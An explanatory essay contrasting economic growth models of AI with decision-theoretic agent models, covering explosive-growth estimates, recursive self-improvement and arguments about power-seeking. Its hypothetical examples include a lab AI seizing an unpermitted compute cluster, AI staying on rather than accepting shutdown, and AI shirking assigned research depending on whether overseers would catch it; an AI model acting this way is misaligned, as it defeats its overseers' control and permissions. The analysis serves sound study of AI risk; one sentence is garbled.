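# How Economists and AI Theorists Model Advanced AI, and Whether Their Training Explains Their Risk Judgments

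## Two ways to model an advanced AI

Economists usually model advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as an input to production, which people own, rent out and combine with other inputs to make goods. Decision theorists, who study how a rational chooser should act, and many computer scientists model it as an agent, a system that chooses actions to bring about outcomes it ranks as better. The economic work is mostly about growth, jobs and income, while the work on AI as an agent is mostly about control. Some researchers who model AI as an agent expect an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. One explanation for the difference is that training in a discipline sets a person's default expectations of AI. This explanation may be wrong, and at least three others could account for the same difference.

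An AI that can run a research laboratory will serve as an example. It reads papers, designs experiments, operates the robots at the bench, orders chemicals and writes up the results. A company owns the chips the AI runs on.

### The laboratory AI as capital

An economist would start with a production function, a formula for how much output a given set of inputs yields. The simplest version is Y = F(K, L), where Y is output, such as usable research results per year. L is labour, the work people do, and K is capital, the durable things people own and use in production, such as buildings, centrifuges and software. The laboratory AI goes into K. A modeller who thinks it does a scientist's job may instead count it as a substitute for L, but somebody still owns it and collects what it earns.

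Suppose one more copy of the AI would add $300,000 worth of results a year, and its owner charges $200,000 in rent. The laboratory rents the copy. Each further copy adds a little less, because there are only so many robots to operate, and the laboratory stops when an extra copy would add only as much as it costs. Other laboratories do the same, and the rent settles where the number of copies they want matches the number on offer. This is an equilibrium, a state in which no participant would gain by changing only their own behavior. The same calculation determines scientists' pay. Their work may become more valuable if there are still tasks the AI cannot do, but if it can do everything they do, nobody will pay them more than the rent on a copy.

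Someone who models AI this way will ask how fast output grows, what happens to wages and who owns the copies, but the model does not determine the answers. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) collects published scenarios that vary widely. The essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of the decade. Goldman Sachs estimates that widespread adoption of AI could add 7% to world output over ten years. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimates only a modest boost.

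The omissions are easy to miss because they are in the assumptions. F(K, L) has no term for what the AI would do if the company tried to switch it off. Welfare economics, which studies how well markets serve people, makes a similar assumption. Its best-known theorem holds that if there is a market for everything people care about, and there is always some small change each person would prefer, then any competitive equilibrium is efficient, meaning nobody can gain without somebody else losing. In *Post-AGI Economies*, Perrier (2026) spells out what the classical theory assumes about the participants: "humans choose, tools do not". Once the laboratory AI orders chemicals on the company's behalf, the one who chooses is no longer the one whose welfare counts.

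Growth figures can also show no sign of a catastrophe until it happens. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superintelligent AI (AI far beyond human ability) would probably kill everyone, has said that he expects growth to stay at about 5% a year until the sudden end. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* includes an extinction scenario based on his view. The paper also has a baseline scenario for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, and world output follows the same path in both scenarios until 2030.

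### The laboratory AI as an agent

The other description starts with a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent ranks as better. Nothing in the definition requires the agent to feel anything. Since actions have uncertain results, the agent compares them by expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by how likely each outcome is:

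EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

where a is an action, o an outcome, and P(o | a) the probability of that outcome if the agent takes that action. Optimisation is the search for the action with the highest score.

In this example, the laboratory AI's utility, U, is 1 if it finds a drug candidate that passes verification and 0 otherwise. It has a 60% chance with the computing time the company has allotted, and a 70% chance if it also takes over an idle cluster in the next department without asking. Taking the cluster raises its expected utility from 0.6 to 0.7, so it does. It acts this way because U doesn't account for the other department's permission, not out of malice. The engineers can add a penalty for using machines without permission, but they would still have to identify whatever else they left out. Decision theorists generalize this worry as instrumental convergence, the claim that agents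 with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation.

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare the problem of designing an AI system's reward to one familiar to economists, that an employer cannot write a contract covering every circumstance. A designer cannot write such a reward either, so people can build a system that optimises without being sure what it is optimising. Researchers call this the alignment problem.

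The natural questions under this approach are what the system has learned to pursue, whether it would accept correction, and how much it could do before anyone noticed. The simple version omits prices and institutions. The calculation above has one chooser and holds the rest of the world fixed, so it leaves out who pays the electricity bill, how a rival company with its own AI would respond, and how many years the drug trials take. It also assumes that the system has a stable utility function, and the evidence on that is mixed. Hadfield and Koh cite several experiments in which language models chose as if they were maximising expected utility, and other work that disputes whether the models' preferences are stable. They think the evidence is too limited to treat AI agents as ordinary economic agents.

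The two descriptions share most of their mathematics. Hadfield and Koh note that the standard framework for designing artificial agents, in which a system acts step by step without seeing the full state of the world, is a special case of a decision problem that economists already analyse. Economists also routinely write utility functions for consumers and voters. The capital model of the laboratory gives a utility function only to the company, while the agent model also gives one to the AI, on the view that the AI has preferences or behaves as if it did. The AI's ranking of outcomes may then differ from the company's.

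### Economists who worry and computer scientists who do not

The training hypothesis is easier to test because the professions do not each keep to their own model. Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, wrote one of the fullest defences of the model of AI as a tool, *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to have large effects, but they expect those effects to take decades and people to stay in charge.

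In its argument about speed, "AI as Normal Technology" separates the invention of a method from the later steps of turning it into products, getting people to use them, and rearranging organisations around them. Factories had electric power for nearly forty years before it did much for productivity, because the gains came only when owners redesigned the factory floor. The delay can be even longer where errors are dangerous. A widely sold tool for predicting sepsis did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. In testing, its inputs had included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, information that nobody has when a prediction would be useful.

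Narayanan and Kapoor make a separate argument about control. The standard worry is that more capable AI gains more power, and with enough power it escapes control. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that nobody can keep a very capable system from gaining power, so they work on its goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead limit the power such a system gains, through audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and the security rule of least privilege, which gives a system access only to what its job requires. In the example above, the laboratory AI would not have the credentials to use the cluster next door.

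Their argument depends heavily on the belief that AI working alone will rarely do much better than people working with AI. To make this testable, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They exclude military AI, and they describe a median outcome without giving probabilities, so it is unclear how likely they think very bad outcomes are. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems begin to recursively improve their own design.

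*AI is not normal technology*, a reply, objects that gradual early effects do not make a technology continuous with earlier ones. This is a fair objection to anyone who infers that AI is safe because its effects arrive slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor say in the guide that their economic and safety arguments barely overlap, and that a reader can coherently accept one and doubt the other. A reader convinced by the history of electrification therefore still needs a separate reason to think that a capable system will stay within its permissions.

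Some economists also expect or model catastrophic outcomes from AI. Jakub Growiec, an economics professor who wrote *Accelerating Economic Growth* (2022), calls himself a doomer. He proposes a production function that separates physical work from information processing, regardless of whether people or machines do them. Hadfield and Koh describe an equilibrium model by the economists Ely and Szentes that treats AI as a factor of production and has an outcome about as bad as any in the agent literature. In the model, machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. If some machines copy themselves faster than intended and buyers cannot reliably tell which, then in every stable equilibrium those machines take over production and human consumption falls to zero.

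### The training hypothesis and its rivals

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, states the hypothesis most bluntly in his post *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* (2025). He thinks an economics course teaches four habits that mislead people about AI that can do on its own what ambitious adults do, such as founding companies and learning new trades.

He first criticises the habit of sorting the world into labour and capital, which leads economists to class AI as capital, like an injection-moulding machine, and so never ask about its motives. He also objects to the expectation that markets settle. More workers do not make work worthless in the long run, since there is always more to do, while making more of a product tends to make it cheaper. AI of this kind would have both properties, so in his view growth in its market would drive further growth and the market would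 never settle. He also criticises the reliance on gross domestic product (GDP), which can stay modest while a cheap technology transforms everything, and the textbook emphasis on mutually beneficial trade. He grants that trade is better than isolation, but argues that a party that is strong enough may gain more by killing people and taking their things.

One commenter replied to the point about markets that supply and demand can balance at each moment while price and quantity keep changing, and that shortages of chips or electricity could slow the loop. This seems right as a matter of definition, so Byrnes's remaining claim is about how fast the loop would run.

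Byrnes bases the hypothesis on reading economists and talking with them. Growiec, replying to the post, reported the same impression of his colleagues, who in his experience tacitly assume that AI will always be a tool that people use. Their agreement is some evidence, but neither had a comparison group. Byrnes also says that other professions have similar habits, with engineers picturing today's language models and military people picturing a weapon. The general hypothesis is therefore that training in any discipline gives students a default picture of AI, which shapes what they expect.

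Selection, rather than training, might explain why the two professions judge AI risk differently. People who already believe that institutions cope with shocks may be drawn to economics, and people who already find thinking machines plausible may be drawn to computer science.

Another possibility is that the groups are imagining different machines. A commenter told Byrnes that economists leave out AI coups because they do not expect AI to be able or inclined to stage them, not because they mistake it for an ordinary tool like a lathe. Byrnes replied that he does not object to economists who say this openly, only to those who never consider the possibility. Definitions certainly affect forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a large expert survey whose median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for the full automation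 of labour. However, in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) traced most of the disagreement among their experts to beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less of it to the pace of progress. This weakens the idea that the experts differ only about timing, but the finding concerns economic effects, and experts could still interpret "highly capable" differently.

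The remaining rival explanation is that the groups treat evidence and uncertainty differently. Two people can picture the same machine and disagree about how much an argument without precedent should change their minds. Another of Byrnes's commenters credited economists with a healthy suspicion of grand claims and thought most of academia shared it, in which case economists would look much like historians or chemists. Superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-run forecasts, are a helpful comparison because they share forecasting skill but no particular degree. This explanation overlaps with the hypothesis, because someone could have learned the suspicion in an economics course. It competes with the hypothesis only to the extent that the suspicion came from somewhere else.

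### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can show which conclusions follow from which assumptions. If an ordinary economic model produces disaster once the modeller lets machines escape their owners' control, then the tools of economics do not rule out disaster, and economists do not expect it because of the assumptions they choose. Market prices, especially interest rates, give some evidence of what investors will back with money, but they combine the views of people in every profession into one number.

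Surveys are the direct way to learn whether economists and AI specialists differ, and whether the gap is large compared with the spread within each group. They cannot separate the effects of training from those of selection, because respondents have already both chosen their field and studied it. In forecasting tournaments, participants answer the same precisely worded questions and argue about them. If they disagreed only because they were imagining different AI systems, their forecasts should converge as they talk. Studies of the reasons experts give can show whether economists cite equilibrium and trade, though people are not always right about why they believe things.

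Studies of students come closest to showing whether training shapes risk judgments. A researcher can question the same people before and after a course, along with similar people who did not take it, to learn whether the course changed their views or they already held them. Observing deployed AI systems would instead help show whether the systems behave more like rented equipment or more like something with its own aims. It could show that one group's expectations were better than another's without showing where those expectations came from.

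## Growth theory with AI as capital

Growth economists have used closely related equations to reach different conclusions about AI. Some argue that it will barely raise productivity, others that it could make output grow without limit. They disagree mostly about how many tasks machines can take over and whether research is one of them.

### Acemoglu's estimate

In the task model, production consists of many tasks, such as drafting a contract or reading an X-ray, and a firm assigns each one to workers or machines, whichever is cheaper. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses this model to estimate what AI will add to the economy. He applies a version of Hulten's theorem, in which the gain in productivity equals the affected tasks' share of the economy times the average cost saving on them. The calculation for a country is the same as for a firm that spends 10% of its budget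 on bookkeeping and saves 2% of its budget when bookkeeping becomes 20% cheaper.

MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives the inputs. Researchers at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania estimated in 2023 that AI might affect about 20% of US job tasks. A 2024 study of computer vision found that within ten years firms could profitably automate about 23% of the vision tasks that machines will eventually be able to do. The average cost saving is about 27%.

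0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 ≈ 0.012

That would be a gain of 1.2% over a decade. But the 27% is a saving on labour, which makes up only about 57% of the cost. Multiplying by 0.57 gives 0.71%, the figure in Acemoglu's April 2024 draft, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a blog post about the draft, warns that 0.71% is the total for ten years. The blogger would have found 0.71 percentage points a year plausible. Acemoglu then cuts the total to less than 0.55%, because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy to learn.

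The result is very sensitive to the inputs. If AI affected half of all tasks, and firms automated 80% of those and saved 50% on labour, the same multiplication would give about 11% over the decade, or 1.1 percentage points a year.

All three inputs also describe older systems. The 23% comes from computer vision, where a firm may have to pay for a system built for one job, while an office can give a general-purpose agent a new task in plain English. *When AI builds itself*, an account by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its staff copying snippets of code out of chatbots in 2023–2025 and agents writing and editing code on their own, sometimes entire files, in 2025–2026. This suggests that the estimates are too low for programming, but not necessarily for the whole economy, most of which is not programming.

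Acemoglu's omission of research matters more. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that he claims to cover all of AI's macroeconomic effects but leaves out the most important channels. A cost saving raises output once, but faster discovery would add to growth every year, which no choice of the three inputs can capture.

### Weak links

Hulten's theorem works well for small savings. When a task becomes nearly free, the result depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Suppose a laboratory has two equally weighted tasks, analysing data (x₁) and running experiments (x₂). A standard formula for its output is

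Y = (½x₁^ρ + ½x₂^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula simplifies to

Y = 2 / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂)

If analysis and experiments both start with a productivity of 1, output is 1. If AI makes analysis ten times as productive while experiments stay the same, output rises to 1.82. It reaches 1.998 when analysis is a thousand times as productive, and 2 when analysis is infinitely productive. Experiments are a weak link, a task that limits total output however productive the other task becomes.

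This assumes that the analysts have nothing else to do. If they all move to the bench and double the number of experiments, output reaches 4. Other elasticities give very different answers:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output if the analysts stay put | Output if they move to experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 2.52 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 32 |
| 0.9 | 512 | 1,024 |
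| 1 or more | no limit | no limit |

The tenfold gain in analysis also shifts spending toward the experiments. At σ = 0.5, if each task earns what it adds to output, the experiments' share of total cost rises from 50% to 91%, so further gains in analysis affect only 9% of the budget. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol. Sectors where productivity hardly rises take a growing share of spending, partly because they have to match the wages their workers could earn elsewhere.

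*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2018), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, centres on this mechanism and models AI as the latest form of automation. The model can explain why growth has stayed fairly steady through two centuries of automation. It also allows for a future in which machines do nearly everything but the few remaining tasks limit growth.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) shows that the same formula can support the opposite conclusion. If AI does all but a share f of tasks for free, and people move to the tasks that remain, output rises by a factor of (1/f)^(1/(1−σ)). At σ = 0.5 this is 1/f², so automating half of all tasks multiplies output by 4, and automating 90% of them multiplies it by 100. The last tasks automated add the most output, so if AI took over the same number of tasks every year, growth would be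 slow for a long time and then extremely fast.

Erdil and Besiroglu take their range for σ, 0.45 to 0.87, from estimates of how easily capital replaces labour in the US economy, which is not quite the same as how easily one task replaces another. The range is also too wide to be much use here. With 10% of tasks left to people, the formula gives a 66-fold increase in output at the low end and roughly a 49-million-fold increase at the high end. The second number is not believable, and Erdil and Besiroglu warn that the assumption of unlimited input breaks down. They calculated that all the world's computing hardware at the time could run at most about 100 million simulated workers. Their more modest claim still holds, that weak links do not rule out a very large rise in output if there are few of them, but a hundredfold rise spread over a century is only about 5% growth a year.

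### Automating research

Charles Jones wrote down the most widely used equation for the production of ideas in 1995:

Ȧ = δL^λA^(1−β)

A is the stock of ideas, measured by the productivity they bring, and Ȧ is how much it grows in a year. L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work. A positive β means that ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

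Ȧ/A = δL^λ / A^β

With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows as A rises. For growth to stay constant, L^λ has to grow as fast as A^β, so ideas grow at λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. This ratio is the return to research. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated it at about 0.32 for US productivity, so research effort has to grow about 3% a year for productivity to grow 1%. The supply of human researchers ultimately depends on population, so under this theory growth will slow as population growth does.

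Now let AI do the research. Tom Davidson and colleagues modelled this in 2026, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains the key step. If AI can do research as well as a person, the research workforce is the amount of computing power, C, times the efficiency of the AI software, which is now what A measures. Substituting L = CA gives

Ȧ/A = δC^λ × A^(λ−β)

Better software now means more researchers, so a higher A increases research effort as well as making further improvements harder to find. If λ is smaller than β, growth still slows. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is larger, the growth rate rises with every improvement, even with a fixed number of chips. For example, if software efficiency starts growing at 50% a year and λ − β is 0.2, the growth rate is 66% by the time efficiency has quadrupled, and efficiency becomes infinite in the equation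 after ten years. If λ − β is −0.2, the growth rate at the same point is 38% and falling.

An economy can also accelerate without meeting this condition, because it can invest in machines as well as ideas. Suppose investment in everything people can accumulate grows at a rate g. Research then adds (λ/β)g to the growth of output. The physical inputs add dg, where d is the percentage by which output rises when all of them rise by 1%. If

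λ/β + d > 1

output grows faster than the investment that produced it, which pays for faster investment in the next round. Erdil and Besiroglu prove that this is the condition for explosive growth in their model. With a return to research of 0.32, d has to exceed 0.68.

Today the sum is below 1 because nobody can manufacture workers. Machines and buildings alone give a d of about 0.3, the value Erdil and Besiroglu use for capital, which makes the sum about 0.62. If AI can do all the work people do, investors can accumulate labour too. A second factory with the same machines and the same staff should make as much as the first, so d is close to 1 and the sum is about 1.32. In this model, AI makes growth explosive because it turns labour into capital, and its intelligence matters only because it makes that possible.

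Several economists reached similar conclusions earlier. Aghion and his co-authors found conditions under which automated research leads to a singularity, meaning infinite output in finite time. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek's survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, first published in 2020 and revised in 2026, covers models that range from a moderate speed-up in growth to a singularity. Davidson's 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, adds a historical argument. Until about 1900, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This loop broke when richer people began having fewer children, but AI workers could restore it. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Davidson tentatively gave a 30% chance of growth above 30% a year this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

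### Even odds and nine objections

Erdil and Besiroglu also define explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30% in a year, excluding recoveries from a crash. They think it could happen even without new ideas, if AI workers are cheap enough to copy. They assume the human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second, which puts the cost of an equivalent AI worker at about $15,000 at 2023 prices, not counting any robot body. If people invest 20% of output, their formula gives growth of about 30% a year. If the brain does ten times as much computation, which their source considers possible, it gives about 6%. Cheaper hardware would close the gap over time, but the result depends heavily on how much computation the brain does, which neuroscientists have not settled.

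They then go through nine objections and estimate how likely each is to prevent explosive growth once AI can do most or all human work:

| Objection | Reply | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | The rules would have to hold almost everywhere for decades, against strong incentives | 10–33% |
| Land, energy or physical capital runs short | Energy use could grow about a thousandfold and built-up land more than sixtyfold | 10–33% |
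| Automation takes too long | Even a slow transition would probably take 30 to 40 years, with most of the growth at the end | 10–33% |
| People cannot align AI well enough to rely on it | This would have to leave people with a large share of tasks that are hard to replace | 10–33% |
| Official statistics miss the growth | Statistical agencies would have the money and the reason to adapt | 10–33% |
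| Research turns out to be harder than expected | Copying AI workers could be enough without new ideas | 1–10% |
| People prefer goods and services from other people | This probably covers only 5–10% of tasks | 1–10% |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | None of them could replace labour in general | 1–10% |
| Physical laws limit output | The known limits are still very far away | 1–10% |

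Erdil and Besiroglu's reply on regulation is weaker than it looks, because its main historical case involves a different kind of ban. England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, and failed to stop either between the 1780s and the 1840s. Those bans were meant to keep a technology from foreigners while the English went on using it, whereas a government that wanted less automation would be restricting its use at home. Erdil and Besiroglu also concede that large training runs are easy to find, which should make them easier to regulate.

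Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not (33–66%) given AI of this kind, and that anything below 20% is unreasonably low. If the objections in the table were independent, and each had a probability in the middle of its range, the chance that none of them succeeded would be about 24%. Their estimate is higher because they think the objections are correlated. On their view, if many capable AI systems can get around one bottleneck, they can probably get around the others. This seems plausible, but it's a judgment about how much intelligence can achieve that does not come from growth theory.

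### Recursive self-improvement

The newest models are mainly about AI that improves AI. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) calls the conditions in Davidson's 2026 work demanding, and notes that Jones, in a 2026 review, considers both futures with explosive growth and futures where bottlenecks limit it.

Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, points out that growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. If Ȧ = A log A, for instance, A grows as an exponential of an exponential, but it is finite at every date. He also introduces the generation time, which is the time from one AI system to the successor it helps to build. If that takes six months, there are only twenty generations in ten years, and twenty finite improvements add up to a finite improvement. A singularity requires the generation time to shrink towards zero. Ord expects very fast growth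 to end when developers cannot shorten the generation time any further. His argument is not very reassuring, since twenty large improvements could still be far more than anyone is ready for.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the loop is already strong enough. They look for a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. Their condition is a product of three terms:

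return to research × effect of AI capabilities on research effort × effect of software efficiency on capabilities > 1

Each effect is the percentage change that follows from a 1% change. In the model where L = CA, the last two terms multiply to 1, so the condition is again that λ exceeds β. The more general version covers AI that helps with research but cannot yet do all of it.

The first term is the growth of software efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Cunningham and his co-authors collect estimates of efficiency growth for frontier models, which range from about 2.5-fold to tenfold a year. If research effort tripled each year, the return would be about 0.8 at the bottom of that range and 2.1 at the top. Both are well above the 0.32 for the US economy, so a model of AI research that uses the economy-wide figure may be too pessimistic. The growth of research effort is also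 uncertain, because AI companies do not publish how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers.

To test the whole condition, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of how capable models are. For the condition to hold, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. From reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, they estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since the launch of coding agents, although it has been rising. In a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of the co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The gap between 9% and 15% is therefore weak evidence that the loop was too weak in September 2026, and very little evidence about 2028.

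*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses a similar threshold as a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. Above the threshold, an improvement in AI's research ability raises productivity enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of further progress. On this account, no particular level of intelligence sets off the process.

Weak links can also stop an acceleration after it has begun. Suppose training a model involves two necessary steps, and AI makes only one of them cheaper. As in the laboratory example, the total cost can never fall below the cost of the other step. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that helps to optimise an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. The robot can be very useful while there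 is low-hanging fruit, but its early harvest is little guide to how much it will help at the top of the tree.

AI might also improve at tasks that are easy to check, such as code and mathematics, but not much at other work. AI research would then accelerate while GDP hardly changed. On the other hand, AI companies can spend their revenue on more chips, which relieves one of the bottlenecks. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* reports that the world's AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022.

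The standard growth equations do not imply modest effects from AI if AI could replace labour, though Byrnes may be right that economics courses leave people with modest expectations. A sceptical economist has to base that scepticism on a low elasticity, a small share of automatable tasks or a poor return to research.

### An input with aims of its own

Erdil and Besiroglu treat misalignment as a reason why firms might not be able to rely on AI for some tasks, which raises f, the share of tasks not automated. This makes sense for a chatbot that invents references, because somebody has to check them, but not for an AI that does every task well while pursuing something its owners would not want. For such an AI, f is zero, so in the model automation is complete and growth is very fast.

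World output would not necessarily reveal the problem either. Erdil and Besiroglu mention that if AI systems could own property and buy things, output would reflect their preferences as well as people's. An economy could then grow explosively by producing goods for AI systems.

The models of self-improvement have the same gap. Ord warns that one unaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all its successors, but he sets risks aside to study the dynamics. Anthropic says that AI able to build its own successors might increase the risk of people losing control. In the equation L = CA, all of the AI's labour goes into the research its owner has chosen. A modeller could instead write L = θCA, where θ is the fraction of its effort that the AI devotes to that research. θ would depend on what the AI is trying to achieve, what it knows about its overseers and what it expects to happen if they catch it,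 but growth theory has no equation for any of these.

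## Decision theory with AI as an agent

In the growth equations, the laboratory AI puts all its effort into the research its owner has chosen. Decision theory can treat that effort as the AI's own choice, because it starts from how an agent ranks outcomes. Some researchers use it to argue that capable AI agents would endanger people by default. Their argument has four premises:

1. Sufficiently capable AI systems will act as if they pursue goals.
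2. Resources and continued operation are useful for most goals.
3. Training does not guarantee that a system ends up with the goal its developers intended.
4. A sufficiently capable agent with the wrong goal could prevail over people who tried to stop it.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) sets out and criticises a longer version of the argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith adds that such systems will be feasible by 2070, that people will have strong incentives to build them, and that a full loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe. Almost all the mathematical work is about goals and the means to them. Whether training works, and whether people could stop a system that went wrong, are mostly empirical questions.

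### From consistent choices to goals

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the expected-utility theorem in the 1940s. It is about choices between lotteries. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 60% chance of finding a drug candidate and a 40% chance of finding nothing. The theorem applies to any agent whose preferences meet four conditions:

- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
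- **Transitivity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence:** if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a lottery between A and C to the same lottery with B in place of A.

For such an agent there is a utility function U, and the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. U is unique apart from its zero point and unit, which are as arbitrary as those of Celsius and Fahrenheit. The theorem guarantees only that someone who knew the agent's preferences could describe them this way, so the agent doesn't have to calculate anything.

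According to the coherence argument, an agent whose preferences depart from expected-utility theory would waste resources. Suppose the laboratory AI prefers supplier A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $100 to switch to a supplier it prefers. Starting from A, it pays to switch to C, then to B, then back to A, and loses $300. In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Shah describes the general claim that such an agent must be following a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy never does worse and certainly does better in at least one situation. Developers would want to remove such waste, so advanced AI should end up looking like an expected-utility maximiser.

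The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no theorem establishes this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes the four conditions and doesn't mention dominated strategies. Completeness is the easiest condition to doubt. Suppose an AI prefers a large grant to a slightly smaller one but cannot rank either against a new microscope. It might swap the large grant for the microscope, then the microscope for the smaller grant, and end up worse off. But it can avoid this loss by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already given up, even though no utility function represents its preferences.

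Some readers objected that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem still deserves to be called a coherence theorem. That seems to be a dispute about a name, and it doesn't close the gap. Tarsney (2025) assumes expected-utility maximisation for his results in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, but he calls the assumption substantive and doubts that optimisation would eliminate every other kind of agent.

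Shah's objection is different, and I think more damaging to the coherence argument is hard to find.

Even if AI systems maximise expected utility, we cannot predict their behaviour from that fact alone, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that knocks over a beaker every morning is coherent if its utility function is 1 for histories in which it does so and 0 for all others, and it has no use for more computing power.

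Grace (2021) replies in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that the pressure to be coherent still pushes AI systems towards goals. That is much weaker than a proof that they will have goals, and commercial incentives support the premise better. Tarsney notes that a developer can turn a language model into an agent by having it plan towards a user's objective, carry out the plan and adjust to the results. Companies have a reason to build such agents because the agents can do work that people are now paid to do.

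### The same means for different ends

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have "drives", tendencies that appear unless somebody explicitly counteracts them, such as a tendency to improve themselves. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, divided the argument into two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so high intelligence does not imply good intentions. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some things raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. For example, an AI built to calculate digits of pi could calculate more of them with more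 computers, and would calculate none if somebody switched it off. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom tentatively suggested that existential catastrophe might be the default outcome.

Bostrom argues that if something would be useful to an agent, the agent will probably pursue it. Gallow rejects this inference in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, he notes, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values his time more and would probably fail. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to accumulate resources first.

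Some people reply that a superintelligence would lose very little by taking these detours. Gallow answers that what counts as a loss depends on what the agent wants, so anyone who says the loss is small has already assumed something about the superintelligence's desires.

### Counting reward functions

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to make the claim precise by counting. They used Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves step by step through a finite set of states. A reward function gives each state a number, its reward, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can.

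Here is a small problem in the same style. The laboratory AI can let the engineers switch it off, which puts it in the state Off permanently. Or it can stay on, in which case it next chooses chemistry, biology or physics and remains there. The AI is patient, so only its final state matters. If the four final states have rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0 in some order, there are 24 possible reward functions:

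| Final state with the highest reward | Reward functions | Best first move |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 6 | Accept shutdown |
| Chemistry | 6 | Stay on |
| Biology | 6 | Stay on |
| Physics | 6 | Stay on |

Staying on is the best first move for 18 of the 24 reward functions. With 99 projects instead of three, it would be best for 99% of reward functions.

The result does not depend on the particular numbers. If Off is best under a reward function, swapping the rewards of Off and chemistry makes chemistry best, so the AI should stay on. Each reward function that favours shutdown can therefore be matched with its own reward function that favours staying on, so those favouring shutdown can never outnumber those favouring staying on.

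The theorem generalises this swap. The rewards in any reward function can be rearranged among the states. If one set of long-run outcomes contains a relabelled copy of another set, and neither overlaps with the agent's remaining options, at least as many of these rearrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. This holds for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. A related result covers agents that care less about later rewards, but it requires stricter symmetries. For instance, if the laboratory AI cared only about its next state, equal numbers of rearrangements would favour each first move, because each leads to only one next state.

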